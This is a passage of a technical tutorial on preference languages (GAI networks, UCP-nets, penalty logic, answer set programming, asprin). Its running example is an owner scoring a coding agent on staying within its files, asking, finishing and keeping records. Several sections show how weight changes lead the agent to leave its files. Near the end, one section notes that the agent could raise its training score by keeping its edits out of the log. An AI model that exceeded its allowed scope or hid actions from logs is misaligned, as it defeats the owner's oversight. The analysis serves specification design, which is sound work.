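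Bacchus and Grove point out that the graph can hide structure. If three attributes have a separate table for each pair, the graph is a triangle, but one large table over all three gives the same triangle. An author therefore has to keep the list of tables as well as the graph. The tables also have to stay small enough for people to fill in. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, consider it unreasonable to ask people for tables over more than three attributes.

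### Finding the best outcome one attribute at a time

Gonzales and Perny arrange the tables in a GAI network. Each node is the attribute set of one table, and each link carries the attributes that two tables share. The coding agent's network has one link:

```
[S, A] ---- S ---- [S, R]          [F]
```

A program can find the best outcome by variable elimination, which removes one attribute at a time and remembers the best score still possible:

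1. Remove A, which appears only in $u_1$. If the agent stays, not asking is best and gives 10. If it leaves, asking is best and gives 4.
2. Remove R, which appears only in $u_3$. Keeping a record is best in both cases and gives 0.
3. Remove S by adding these results. Staying gives 10 and leaving gives 4, so the program chooses $s$.
4. Remove F. Finishing gives 2.

The best total is 12. Going back through the steps with S set to $s$ gives $\bar{a}$, $r$ and $f$, so the best outcome is $s\bar{a}fr$, the same as in the CP-net.

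Taking the largest entry from each table would be simpler than elimination, but those entries may require different values of the same attribute, in which case no outcome combines them all. In *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, Gonzales and Perny work through a problem with eight attributes and 1,440 outcomes, which six tables describe with 37 numbers. The largest entries add up to 49, but they conflict in this way, and elimination finds that the highest total any outcome reaches is 44.

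The amount of computation depends on how the tables overlap. Removing an attribute creates a temporary table over every attribute that shared a table with it. A shared a table only with S, so removing A created a temporary table with two entries. Removing S first would have created one over A and R, with four entries. If S shared tables with ten attributes instead of two, removing it last would still keep every temporary table at two entries, but removing it first would create one with 1,024.

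Sometimes no removal order keeps the computation small. If four attributes form a ring, with a table for each neighbouring pair, removing any of them puts its two neighbours in a common table. Gonzales and Perny handle rings by combining the tables into larger ones in advance, which gives up some of the original independence. In the extreme case where every pair of twenty yes-or-no attributes has a table, the specification has 190 tables and 760 numbers, but the first removal creates a temporary table with $2^{19}$ = 524,288 entries. Finding the best outcome can therefore take a lot of computation even when the specification is short, although scoring a given outcome still takes only 190 lookups.

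Elimination can also handle the case where the agent cannot finish without leaving its files. Gonzales and Perny suggest building such constraints into the tables as penalties. Here that means adding a table over S and F with a prohibitive penalty for $sf$. Eliminating F then gives 0 points if the agent stays and 2 if it leaves. Adding the other results gives 10 for staying and 6 for leaving, so the agent stops with the task unfinished.

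### What one number does

That decision depends on $w$, the number of points for finishing, which is 2 here. The best outcome outside the files, $\bar{s}afr$, totals $4+w$. The worst outcome inside them, $sa\bar{f}\bar{r}$, totals 7; in it the agent asks needlessly, leaves the task unfinished and keeps no record. If $w$ is below 3, every outcome in which the agent stays inside the files beats every outcome in which it leaves them, as if the owner had written "$s$ over $\bar{s}$ whatever the rest".

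As $w$ rises, this priority gives way one outcome at a time:

| When $w$ exceeds | $\bar{s}afr$ also beats |
|---|---|
| 3 | $sa\bar{f}\bar{r}$ (7 points) |
| 4 | $sa\bar{f}r$ (8 points) |
| 5 | $s\bar{a}\bar{f}\bar{r}$ (9 points) |
| 6 | $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ (10 points) |

At 7, an agent that asks, leaves its files and finishes the task scores 11, while one that stays within them without finishing still scores 10. An agent that cannot finish within its files will now ask and then leave them. Above 10, leaving them without asking would score higher than stopping.

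This reversal can happen without anyone changing a number about scope. The owner might raise $w$ from 2 to 7 because the agent gives up too easily, and the edit would look like a change to one small table about finishing. The priority of scope depends only on how numbers in different tables compare, so a reviewer has to compare $4+w$ with 7 after every such edit. In a CP-net, reversing the priority would require an explicit statement.

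Even when $w$ is 2, the priority covers only outcomes that are certain. Suppose the agent can stop and score 10, or carry on with a probability $q$ of ending up outside its files without having asked or kept a record. Carrying on scores 12 if all goes well and −3 if it doesn't, so the average is $12-15q$. An agent that maximises average utility carries on whenever $q$ is below 2/15, or about 13%. To bring the acceptable risk down to 1%, the owner would have to lower the bad outcome's score from −3 to −188.

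### Why a single entry has no meaning alone

Suppose somebody adds 4 to both $s$ entries of $u_1$ and subtracts 4 from both $s$ entries of $u_3$:

| Table | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1(S,A)$ | $s\bar{a}$ 10, $sa$ 8, $\bar{s}a$ 4, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ 0 | $s\bar{a}$ 14, $sa$ 12, $\bar{s}a$ 4, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ 0 |
| $u_3(S,R)$ | $sr$ 0, $s\bar{r}$ −1, $\bar{s}r$ 0, $\bar{s}\bar{r}$ −5 | $sr$ −4, $s\bar{r}$ −5, $\bar{s}r$ 0, $\bar{s}\bar{r}$ −5 |

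Every outcome in which the agent stays gains four points in one table and loses them in the other, so no total changes. But anyone who read only the new $u_3$ would wrongly conclude that the owner prefers leaving with a record to staying with one. It is more dangerous to conclude wrongly that the owner prefers staying. If the owner's $u_3$ gave 20 points to $\bar{s}r$, the agent would do best to leave its files, but a reviewer who read only $u_1$ would still see staying well ahead.

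*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes utility as flowing from one table to another through the attributes they share. In its example, two entries of 10 and 5 become 5 and 10 without changing the totals. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives the general rule that two sets of tables for the same utility function differ only by constants and amounts that depend on shared attributes, all of which cancel out in the total. Plain additive tables share no attributes, so only constants can move between them, and the order within each table is reliable.

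In a GAI model, a reader can still safely compare two entries of a table if they agree on every attribute that the table shares with other tables. For example, in both versions of $u_3$, a missing record subtracts one point inside the files and five outside. To judge whether staying is better than leaving, the reader has to add up the tables.

### Giving the entries a fixed meaning

One repair is to build the tables from a reference outcome. Braziunas and Boutilier take the construction from Fishburn. The author puts the tables in order and fills in the first with the utilities of complete outcomes, keeping all attributes outside the table at their reference values. Each later table contains only what the earlier ones have not yet counted. With $s\bar{a}fr$ as the reference and the coding agent's tables in their original order, the two that share S become

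$$u_1(S,A)=u(S,A,f,r),\qquad u_3(S,R)=u(S,\bar{a},f,R)-u(S,\bar{a},f,r)$$

where a capital letter stands for either value of the attribute. The entries of $u_1$ are now 12, 10, 6 and 2. The 6 for $\bar{s}a$ is the utility of leaving after a question, finishing and keeping a record. The table $u_3$ stays as it was, and its −5 is the loss from a missing record when the agent has left its files.

The meaning of the entries depends on the order in which the author fills in the tables, though. If the author starts with the table for S and R, the one for S and A becomes $s\bar{a}$ 0, $sa$ −2, $\bar{s}a$ 4, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ 0. Leaving after a question now has the highest entry. That is correct, because each entry measures the effect of asking compared with not asking, but a reader who didn't know the order would be alarmed. Grabisch and Labreuche give a case in which a value in one of the tables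 built this way falls when an attribute improves, even though the total never does.

Braziunas and Boutilier scale the values in each table from 0 to 1 and give each table a separate weight for its importance. They developed this form so that a program could ask people about a few attributes at a time. For S and R, with A held at $\bar{a}$, the scaled values are 1 for $sr$, 0.93 for $s\bar{r}$, 0.33 for $\bar{s}r$ and 0 for $\bar{s}\bar{r}$, and the weight is 15. The 0.33 means that the owner is indifferent between getting $\bar{s}r$ (leaving with a record) for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of $sr$ and a two-thirds chance of $\bar{s}\bar{r}$.

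A must have a fixed value because the strength of a preference can depend on attributes in neighbouring tables even when its direction does not. In an example by Gonzales and Perny, the probability that makes a person indifferent is 0.467, 0.505 or 0.519, depending on a neighbouring attribute. The scaled tables are easier to interpret one at a time, but the total is no longer their weighted sum, because the effect of S appears in two of them and the formula has to subtract the overlap.

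Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if no table covers more than two attributes and no attribute's preferred value depends on the others, the specification's author can choose tables that have no negative entries and in which improving an attribute never lowers an entry. This makes the specification much easier to check. With ten attributes of five values each, confirming that no improvement lowers the total takes 78,125,000 comparisons of outcomes, but only 1,840 comparisons of table entries.

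The coding agent doesn't meet their condition, because the preferred value of A changes with S. Merging S and A into one attribute with four values, ranked $s\bar{a}$, $sa$, $\bar{s}a$, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$, solves this. *Well-formed decompositions of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui, 2022) adds a procedure for removing spurious interactions, so that two attributes appear together in a table only if the person's preferences about them depend on each other.

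### Putting the numbers on a CP-net

An owner who has already written a CP-net can attach the numbers to its rows. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, first presented this combination in 2001. A UCP-net has one table for each attribute, covering the attribute and its parents, and the total is again the sum. The coding agent's utilities fit the five rows exactly:

| Attribute | Condition | Points |
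|---|---|---|
| S | none | $s$ 10, $\bar{s}$ 4 |
| F | none | $f$ 2, $\bar{f}$ 0 |
| R | $s$ | $r$ 0, $\bar{r}$ −1 |
| R | $\bar{s}$ | $r$ 0, $\bar{r}$ −5 |
| A | $s$ | $\bar{a}$ 0, $a$ −2 |
| A | $\bar{s}$ | $a$ 0, $\bar{a}$ −4 |

R needs two rows here because the penalty for a missing record depends on S, although the preferred value of R does not. Every outcome has the same total as before, but the numbers are easier to read. The penalty is two points for a needless question and four for leaving without asking. It is six for leaving the files if the agent otherwise does what the owner wants.

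The numbers must be consistent with the arrows, so Boutilier and colleagues require each attribute to dominate its children, meaning that its own advantage must be at least as large as the most its children's tables can offset. Staying has an advantage of six points. When the agent leaves, A and R can offset at most two of those points, in the case where it has asked and the question is no longer needless, so the tables meet the requirement. A quicker test adds up the largest gap in each child's rows, here 4 + 5 = 9, and compares the sum with 6. The tables fail this test, but they can still meet the requirement because the test is sufficient and not necessary.

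Because of this requirement, a program can find the best outcome in one pass from parents to children, as in an ordinary CP-net, without elimination. However, a UCP-net cannot represent some utilities. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of two attributes with utilities 9 for $ab$, 1 for $a\bar{b}$, 2 for $\bar{a}b$ and 8 for $\bar{a}\bar{b}$. An owner who wants a question and a record to appear together or not at all might write such a table. Each attribute's preferred value depends on the other, so each would have to be the other's parent, and a UCP-net allows no cycles. A GAI network can represent this utility by storing the four numbers in one table.

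As with a cyclic CP-net, the remedy is to merge the attributes, provided that the resulting table stays small. For the coding agent, a single table over S, A and R has eight entries. With the two entries for F, that makes ten numbers, the same as in the three original tables. Merging also removes the risk of misreading the tables, because they no longer share an attribute and only a constant can move between them. Overlapping tables save entries only in larger networks. If S interacted separately with ten attributes, the separate tables would need 40 entries in total, while a merged table would need 2,048.

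## Writing goals, penalties and priorities in logic

A GAI table over eleven attributes would need 2,048 entries to express the rule that the coding agent may mark its work as ready only if the work has passed ten checks. In logic, the rule is one statement, "if the agent marks its work as ready, the work has passed checks 1 to 10", with a numerical penalty for violating it. A weighted formula like this gets only slightly longer with each added attribute.

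### Six penalties for the coding agent

In a formula, a letter such as S is the statement that the attribute has the value yes. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The owner's three GAI tables turn into six penalties:

| Condition | Penalty | What the agent pays for |
|---|---|---|
| ¬S | 6 | leaving its files |
| ¬S ∧ ¬A | 4 | leaving them without asking |
| S ∧ A | 2 | asking a needless question |
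| ¬F | 2 | not finishing the task |
| ¬R | 1 | keeping no record |
| ¬S ∧ ¬R | 4 | leaving its files and keeping no record |

An outcome's utility is 12 (the score of the best outcome) minus its total penalty. The first four penalties are the gaps between the points in the UCP-net's rows. For a missing record, the gap was one point inside the files and five outside, so a penalty of 1 applies everywhere and another 4 applies outside.

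Two outcomes serve as a check against the tables. In $\bar{s}afr$ the only penalty is 6 for leaving, so the value is 12 − 6 = 6, as in the tables. In $\bar{s}\bar{a}f\bar{r}$ the penalties total 6 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 15, so the value is 12 − 15 = −3, and the tables also give 0 + 2 − 5 = −3.

This way of writing preferences is called penalty logic. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (2013), in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, credit it to Pinkas, who proposed it in 1991. They attach each price $\alpha_i$ to a goal $\varphi_i$, and an outcome $\omega$ costs the sum of the prices of the goals it violates:

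$$k(\omega)=\sum_{i\,:\,\omega \text{ violates } \varphi_i}\alpha_i$$

Each goal is the negation of a condition in the table. For example, violating S carries a penalty of 6, and violating S ∨ A carries a penalty of 4, which applies only if the agent leaves without asking. A goal with an infinite penalty must never be violated. Goals may conflict, as in one of the paper's examples, where "b or c" has a penalty of 10, "not b" a penalty of 5 and "not c" a penalty of 7. No outcome satisfies all three, and the best outcome makes b true and c false, for a total penalty of 5.

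An author cannot safely shorten such a list by joining goals. Suppose the author replaces the penalties of 2 for missing F and 1 for missing R with a single penalty of 3 for missing "F and R". An agent that fails to finish then incurs the full 3, so if it stays inside its files, it can skip the record without further penalty.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues also assign each statement the lowest total penalty of any outcome in which it is true. This minimum is 6 for leaving the files, 10 for leaving them without asking, and 2 for not finishing. An owner can use these figures to check a specification. If leaving the files had a lower minimum than not finishing, the agent would leave them whenever that was the only way to finish.

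### Adding up violations or looking at the worst one

Possibilistic logic, which began as a way to reason about uncertain knowledge, ranks outcomes only by the most important goal each one violates. Endriss draws a similar contrast for groups of people. For two people, utilities of 101 and 0 have a higher total than 50 and 50, but are worse if only the worse-off person counts.

With the agent's six penalties, this rule puts scope above everything else. The worst violation is 6 in every outcome where the agent leaves its files, and at most 2 in every outcome where it stays. But all eight outcomes outside the files are tied, so once the agent has left, the specification gives it no reason to ask, finish or keep a record. Of the 120 pairs of outcomes, 43 are tied.

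Comparing violations level by level avoids most of these ties. The author sorts the goals into levels of importance, and a program counts the violations at the highest level. It looks at the next level only if the counts are equal. The table applies all three methods to three outcomes, using the penalties 6, 4, 2 and 1 as levels:

| Outcome | Sum | Worst violation | Violations at levels 6, 4, 2, 1 |
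|---|---|---|---|
| $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ | 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| $\bar{s}afr$ | 6 | 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| $\bar{s}\bar{a}\bar{f}\bar{r}$ | 17 | 6 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |

For this agent, counting violations by level happens to rank all 16 outcomes exactly as summing the penalties does. The two methods disagree when the penalties for several small violations add up to more than the penalty for a large one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call penalties compensatory for this reason. Under priorities, no number of violations at one level can outweigh a single violation at a higher level.

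A more cautious version compares the sets of violated goals at each level instead of the number of violated goals. It leaves $safr$ and $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ incomparable, because one violates the goal about questions and the other violates the goal about finishing. The sum ranks them equally, as the GAI tables did.

### Rules, default negation and answer sets

Penalties rank outcomes, but somebody also has to state which outcomes are possible and how the attributes follow from what the agent did. Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language for all of this. Here is a small program:

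```
edited(config).
outside(config).
left :- edited(X), outside(X).
stays :- not left.
```

The first two lines are facts. `:-` means "if" and a comma in a condition means "and", so the third line is a rule meaning that the agent left its files if it edited some X outside them. The solver derives `left` from these facts. Without the second fact, it could not derive `left` and would derive `stays` from the last rule instead.

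The word `not` expresses default negation, which refers to the absence of information, according to *Rushing and Strolling among Answer Sets* (Fichte, Gaggl and Rusovac, 2021). The condition `not left` holds if nothing in the program establishes `left`.

Default negation also allows a program to have several solutions:

```
stops :- not continues.
continues :- not stops.
```

Each solution is an answer set, a set of facts that the rules reproduce exactly. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2002), in *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming*, give the usual test for a proposed set:

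1. Delete every rule with a `not` condition that the proposed set contradicts.
2. Delete the `not` conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows, and accept the proposed set if the result is the same.

The set containing only `stops` passes because the test deletes the second rule and turns the first into the fact `stops`. The set containing only `continues` passes in the same way. The set containing both facts fails because the test deletes both rules and derives nothing. The empty set fails because the test keeps both rules and derives both facts.

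A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a hard constraint. The line `:- stays, finishes.` eliminates every answer set that contains both facts. A choice rule such as `{finishes}.` lets the solver include a fact or leave it out.

### The coding agent as a program

Suppose again that the agent cannot finish its task without leaving its files. The owner can write:

```
{stays; asks; finishes; records}.
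:- stays, finishes.

:~ not stays.               [6@1, leaves]
:~ not stays, not asks.     [4@1, unasked]
:~ stays, asks.             [2@1, needless]
:~ not finishes.            [2@1, unfinished]
:~ not records.             [1@1, unrecorded]
:~ not stays, not records.  [4@1, hidden]
```

The choice rule generates the 16 outcomes, and the hard constraint removes the four in which the agent both stays and finishes. The other lines are weak constraints, which an answer set may violate with a penalty. In the standard notation of *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019), the brackets contain a weight, a priority level after the `@`, and optional terms, which here name the penalties.

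The solver returns the answer set with `stays` and `records`, which has a penalty of 2. In this answer set, the agent stops with the task unfinished and records what it did. To score an attempt the agent has already made, the owner replaces the choice rule and the hard constraint with facts about that attempt. Owners who find the notation hard to read may prefer the tool in *CNL2ASP* (2023), which translates a restricted form of English into ASP.

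### Moving scope to a higher level

Raising the weight of `unfinished` from 2 to 7 makes the agent leave its files, just as the same change did in the GAI network. The owner can prevent this by changing one line:

```
:~ not stays.               [1@2, leaves]
```

The solver now compares total costs at level 2 and considers level 1 only if they are equal. Under the definition used in *Complex Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (Gebser, Kaminski and Schaub, 2011), one answer set dominates another if it costs less at some level and the two cost the same at every higher level. The eight outcomes in which the agent stays each cost 0 at level 2, and the eight in which it leaves each cost 1. Level 2 is the highest level, so each of the first eight outcomes dominates each of the other eight. The weight on finishing is at level 1, so this result is the same whether that weight is 7 or 7 million.

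A large enough weight can have the same effect as a level. Eiter and colleagues multiply the number of weak constraints by the largest weight and add one, which gives 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 for the agent. If the penalty for leaving is 25 at level 1, the other penalties combined can't outweigh it, since they total 13. But an owner who later raised the weight on finishing to 1,000 would have to recalculate the penalty for leaving as 6 × 1,000 + 1 = 6,001, which is unnecessary with levels.

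The owner gains this security but can no longer say how much scope is worth. Doing nothing ranks above making a one-line change to an outside file, even if a person has approved the change and it would prevent a serious loss of data. The lower level also loses influence if the higher one has many degrees. If level 2 counted the outside files that the agent edited, editing one would rank above editing two, even if the single edit left the task broken and unrecorded.

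Risk makes the loss more obvious. In the earlier gamble, carrying on was better on average if the probability $q$ of leaving the files without asking or keeping a record was below 2/15. If the agent averages penalties separately at each priority level, it must stop for any $q$ above zero, so an agent that can never rule out an accidental edit would do best not to start. Using the weight of 25 instead restores a trade-off. Carrying on then has an average penalty of $34q$ and stopping has a penalty of 2, so the agent accepts a risk of up to 1/17, or about 6%.

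A hard constraint, `:- not stays.`, is stricter than a priority level but gives no guidance after a violation. If the agent has already left its files, the program has no answer set. An infinite penalty in penalty logic has a similar effect, since all eight remaining outcomes then have the same infinite penalty. A priority level still ranks them, and the best is the one in which the agent asks, finishes and keeps a record.

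### Listing alternatives from best to worst

Some owners will find it easier to list acceptable courses of action in order than to put prices on faults. Ordered disjunction, written ×, allows such a list in the head of a rule:

$$\textit{finish inside} \times \textit{stop} \times \textit{ask and leave} \leftarrow \textit{task}$$

A rule can state that an agent with a task should finish it inside its files, stop if that is impossible, and ask and leave if it cannot stop either. Brewka's *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* measures how well an answer set satisfies such a rule by the position of the best alternative that holds. When the agent cannot finish inside its files, stopping satisfies the rule to degree 2, and asking and leaving satisfies it to degree 3, so stopping is preferred.

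With several rules, one answer set is better than another if it satisfies to degree 1 all the rules that the other does and at least one more. If both satisfy the same rules to degree 1, the comparison moves on to degree 2, and so on. Brewka considered adding the degrees up, but that would make sense only if a second choice were equally disappointing under every rule.

The degrees can still mislead, because adding an option that nobody can choose may change which of the available options wins. Charalambidis, Rondogiannis and Troumpoukis (2021), in *A Logical Characterization of the Preferred Models of Logic Programs with Ordered Disjunction*, discuss a traveller who prefers a hotel within walking distance and prefers three stars to two. The only three-star hotel is too far to walk from and the only two-star hotel is close, so the two are incomparable. The traveller then learns of a four-star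 hotel that the funding agency won't pay for, and puts "four stars" at the front of the star-rating list. Three stars become the second choice, so the distant hotel no longer satisfies either rule to degree 1, and the two-star hotel wins.

Another difficulty in the same paper is that a rule counts as fully satisfied when its condition is false. For example, a buyer prefers a Mercedes to a BMW and, given a Mercedes, a petrol model to a diesel, but no petrol Mercedes is available. If the buyer chooses a BMW, the second rule's condition is false, so the rule counts as fully satisfied and the BMW and the diesel Mercedes are incomparable. Charalambidis and colleagues propose a semantics with an extra truth value for "impossible to make true". Under this semantics, a failed first choice counts against an answer set only if the choice was impossible to satisfy in that set.

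### Keeping preferences in a separate program

Answer set optimization, which Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczynski introduced in 2003, separates the description of what is possible from the ranking. An ordinary ASP program generates the answer sets and, as Brik and Remmel (2018), in *Expressing Preferences using Preference Set Constraint Atoms*, explain, a second program specifies preferences among them. The owner could use the same preferences for many tasks and change only the first program. The coding agent's five CP-net rows would look like this:

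```
stays > not stays.
finishes > not finishes.
records > not records.
not asks > asks :- stays.
asks > not asks :- not stays.
```

One answer set is better than another if it does at least as well on every rule and better on at least one. A rule that doesn't apply counts as fully satisfied.

These lines resemble the CP-net but differ in meaning. The CP-net ranks $safr$ above $\bar{s}afr$. Here $safr$ does better on the first rule but worse on the fourth, which doesn't apply to $\bar{s}afr$, so the two are incomparable. Leaving without asking is even incomparable with staying and asking needlessly. The five rules settle 56 of the 120 pairs, compared with 74 for the CP-net. The language also lets an author rank the rules. If the first rule has priority over the other four, the five rules together settle 102 pairs, the same ones as the CP-net with the added statement that $s$ is better than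 $\bar{s}$ whatever the values of the other variables.

### Defining and combining preferences in asprin

Each formalism so far turns statements into a ranking in a fixed way. *asprin* (Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues, 2015) presents a system that lets the person writing the preferences choose the method or program a new one. Every preference has a name and a type. The opening example gives a sauna a weight of 40 and a dive a weight of 70, and uses the type `less(weight)`, which minimises the total. Doing neither is therefore best, followed by the sauna alone, the dive alone, and both.

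Types can also combine other preferences. Leaving questions aside, the owner of the coding agent might write:

```
#preference(scope, less(weight)){1 : not stays}
#preference(work, less(weight)){2 : not finishes, 1 : not records}
#preference(all, pareto){name(scope), name(work)}
#optimize(all)
```

The type `pareto` prefers an answer set only if it is at least as good on both preferences and better on one. If the agent cannot finish inside its files, stopping is better on scope and leaving is better on work, so the program leaves the choice open. To put scope first, the owner changes the third line:

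```
#preference(all, lex){1 : name(scope), 2 : name(work)}
```

Work now matters only between outcomes that are equal on scope. A reader can see this priority from the type `lex` without comparing weights.

The type `subset` prefers one answer set to another if its violations are a proper subset of the other's. This is more cautious than counting violations. Gebser and colleagues give a small program with five answer sets. Minimising the number of listed facts selects one of them, while subset comparison accepts three. Faber, Vallati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Solving Set Optimization Problems by Cardinality Optimization via Weak Constraints* that any answer set with the fewest violations is also optimal under subset comparison. An author who needs only one optimal outcome can therefore count violations, but counting may miss other outcomes that are also optimal under subset comparison.

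To find an optimal answer set, asprin starts with any answer set and repeatedly uses the solver to look for a strictly better one until none exists. With the agent's six penalties at one level, the search might start with an outcome in which the agent leaves its files and does nothing right, for a total penalty of 17. The next call might return an outcome in which the agent asks a question before leaving its files, and finishes and records the task, for a total of 6. The third might return one in which it stops and makes a record, for a total of 2. The fourth call finds nothing better, which proves that 2 is the lowest possible total. The test for "strictly better" is itself a short ASP program, so users can add a new type of preference by writing a new test, without changing the search.

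This flexibility makes asprin slower. On 193 benchmark problems with counts or weights, Brewka and colleagues found that the solver's built-in optimisation took 71 seconds on average, while asprin took 206 seconds and ran out of time on 11 problems. On subset preferences, which the solver did not support directly, asprin solved every problem and averaged 90 seconds. An older system averaged 574 seconds and failed on 130 problems.

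### CP-nets inside asprin

An author can also use a CP-net as one preference among others. Alviano, Romero and Schaub (2019), in *On the Integration of CP-nets in ASPRIN*, added the type `cp`, in which each row of a table becomes a preferred value and its condition:

```
#preference(net, cp){
  stays; finishes; records;
  not asks || {stays};
  asks || {not stays}
}.
```

To test whether one outcome is better than another, their program treats the chain of flips as a plan. It starts from the worse outcome and applies one row at each step. A row can be applied only if its condition holds, and it sets its attribute to the preferred value. If some plan reaches the other outcome, that outcome is better. For example, the plan "apply `stays`, then `not asks`" leads from $\bar{s}afr$ to $s\bar{a}fr$.

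Plans can be long, so with twenty attributes the program may have to allow for 1,048,576 steps in general, or 400 if the graph consists of trees. Alviano and colleagues also tried a limit proportional to the number of attributes, which was faster, but 3 of the 62 answers were not optimal.

CP-nets without cycles allow a shortcut. A new fact for each attribute records whether it has the preferred value in the applicable row of its preference table, and violations higher in the graph take priority over violations below them. The solver can then use weak constraints and its fast built-in methods. This shortcut approximates the original preference relation. *Preference Relations by Approximation*, by Alviano, Romero and Schaub, defines an approximation as a stronger relation that compares more pairs of outcomes. Every outcome it selects is optimal for the CP-net, but it may miss other optimal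 outcomes at first.

This poses the same danger for the coding agent as sorting the outcomes does. If the agent can't finish its task by working only in its own files, and a trainer requests a single optimal answer, the solver's method determines whether the agent may work outside those files.

Combining preference types also lets an author express preferences that a CP-net cannot. An example from Alviano and colleagues can be applied to questions and records. A question without a record has a penalty of 2, a record without a question has a penalty of 1, and having both or neither has no penalty. The record alone is then better than the question alone. A CP-net cannot rank them this way, because any chain of single-attribute changes between them passes through "both" or "neither", each of which is better than the record or the question alone. In asprin, an author can write this preference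 with weights and combine it with a CP-net for the other attributes.

### Mistakes in weighted and default rules

A large weight can look like a priority until the small weights become numerous. Suppose the owner divides the task into four parts and replaces the penalty for not finishing with

```
:~ part(X), not done(X).    [2@1, unfinished, X]
```

Each unfinished part now carries a penalty of 2. If the agent can't do any of the parts inside its files, stopping gives a total penalty of 8, while asking a question, leaving its files and finishing everything gives 6. The agent therefore leaves its files, even though nobody changed a weight. The owner can prevent this by giving scope a higher priority level or by dividing the original 2 points among the parts.

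The terms in the brackets determine which violations count separately, as *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015) explains. If the owner left X out of the line above, the total penalty would be 2 whether the agent had left one part unfinished or all four.

Without the names, the original program would merge different faults. *Technical Report* (2018), a paper on reconciling text annotations, explains that the total penalty is a sum over a set of bracket entries, so identical entries count once. A needless question and an unfinished task would both have the entry `2@1`, so an agent that had failed to finish could ask needless questions without increasing its penalty. An agent that finished the task but left without asking or keeping a record would receive a total penalty of 11 instead of 15, because the two penalties of 4 would merge. In penalty logic, by contrast, violating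 a goal that appears twice doubles the penalty. An author who moves a list of penalties from one notation to the other therefore has to check for duplicates.

Penalties with overlapping conditions are easy to misread. The line `hidden` has a weight of 4, but a missing record outside the files costs 5, because `unrecorded` also applies. An owner who wanted a price of 5 and wrote 5 on that line would get 6. Conditions that exclude each other are safer:

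```
:~ stays, not records.      [1@1, unrecorded]
:~ not stays, not records.  [5@1, hidden]
```

Each line now gives the whole price of a missing record in its own case.

Default negation causes a different kind of mistake because it treats "not known" as "false". Brewka's rule for a free afternoon ranks the cinema above the beach if it is `not hot`. The rule applies when there is no information about the weather, which is a sensible default. The rule `stays :- not left.` has the same form, but if the edit log fails to load, the program has no `edited` facts and cannot derive `left`. It therefore derives `stays`, meaning that the agent stayed in its files. During training, an agent could raise its score by keeping its edits out of the log.

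Missing information can also raise or lower the score. If the log omits a question, the program scores the agent as if it had not asked. It then wrongly deducts 4 points outside the files and fails to deduct 2 points inside them.

ASP has a stronger negation for such cases, written with a minus sign. The fact `-left` holds only if something establishes that the agent did not leave:

```
stays :- -left.
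unknown :- not left, not -left.
```

The program now derives `stays` only from positive evidence. If there is no evidence either way, it derives `unknown`. The owner can add a hard constraint against `unknown` so that the program returns no answer set for that attempt instead of a score.

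## Choosing a language by what it can say and what it costs to compute

The owner of the coding agent can use any of these languages with 16 outcomes and check the result by listing them all. The choice of language matters more with 20 or 40 attributes. A language may be unable to express a wish, may need millions of rows to express it, or may make it impractical to determine which of two outcomes is better. Fargier and Mengin compare the languages built from conditional statements on all three points. Short arguments give the corresponding results for tables of numbers and weighted formulas.

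### Rankings that some languages cannot express

General statements, which may change several attributes at once, can express any ordering, since an author can always write one statement per pair of outcomes. Statements that rank the values of a single attribute cannot. The smallest example from Fargier and Mengin has two attributes:

$$ab \;\succ\; \bar{a}\bar{b} \;\succ\; a\bar{b} \;\succ\; \bar{a}b$$

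For example, $a$ could mean that the coding agent asks a person and $b$ that it records its changes. This owner wants both or, failing that, neither, and would rather have a question alone than a record alone. One-attribute statements can put $ab$ and $\bar{a}\bar{b}$ above the other two outcomes. But they can't rank $ab$ above $\bar{a}\bar{b}$, because a chain of single changes would have to pass through $a\bar{b}$ or $\bar{a}b$, which both rank below $\bar{a}\bar{b}$. Adding "whatever the rest" doesn't help. The statement "$a$ is better than $\bar{a}$ whatever B is" would put $a\bar{b}$ above $\bar{a}\bar{b}$, and the other three such statements also contradict the ranking. Expressing the full ranking also requires two statements that change both attributes at once, $ab$ over $\bar{a}\bar{b}$ and $a\bar{b}$ over $\bar{a}b$.

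Four outcomes have 24 strict rankings. CP-nets can determine 8 of them completely, and adding "whatever the rest" clauses raises the number to 16. The remaining 8, a third of the total, all have the form above.

A language that cannot determine a ranking may still be compatible with it. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) note in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that every ranking is compatible with some CP-net if the graph may contain cycles. Acyclic nets are compatible with far fewer rankings. An acyclic net over A and B must give one of them the same preferred value in every case, so it is incompatible with the ranking above, where the preferred value of each depends on the other.

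Preference trees with one attribute per node have a different limitation. In such a tree, every outcome with the better value of the root attribute ranks above every outcome with the worse value, so the tree cannot express a ranking that no attribute splits this way. Fargier and Mengin give a ranking of eight outcomes that one-attribute statements can express and these trees cannot. Allowing several attributes per node removes the restriction. A single node could hold all the attributes, but its table would then be as long as a list of the outcomes.

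GAI tables and weighted formulas with summed penalties can express every complete ranking, if necessary by assigning a number to each outcome. An author who wants to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked has to use conditional statements or a cautious way of comparing penalties, such as asprin's `subset` type.

### How long the text gets

Even when two languages can express the same ordering, one may need far more text. With $n$ checks, the rule about marking work as ready can be written as $n+1$ loose rules or as a CP-net with $2^n$ rows. For twenty checks, that is 21 rules or 1,048,576 rows.

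Allowing "or" in conditions can save as much. Suppose the agent works on ten files and should mark its work as ready only if each file has passed its tests or received a waiver. One statement can carry the condition

$$(x_1\lor y_1)\land(x_2\lor y_2)\land\dots\land(x_{10}\lor y_{10})$$

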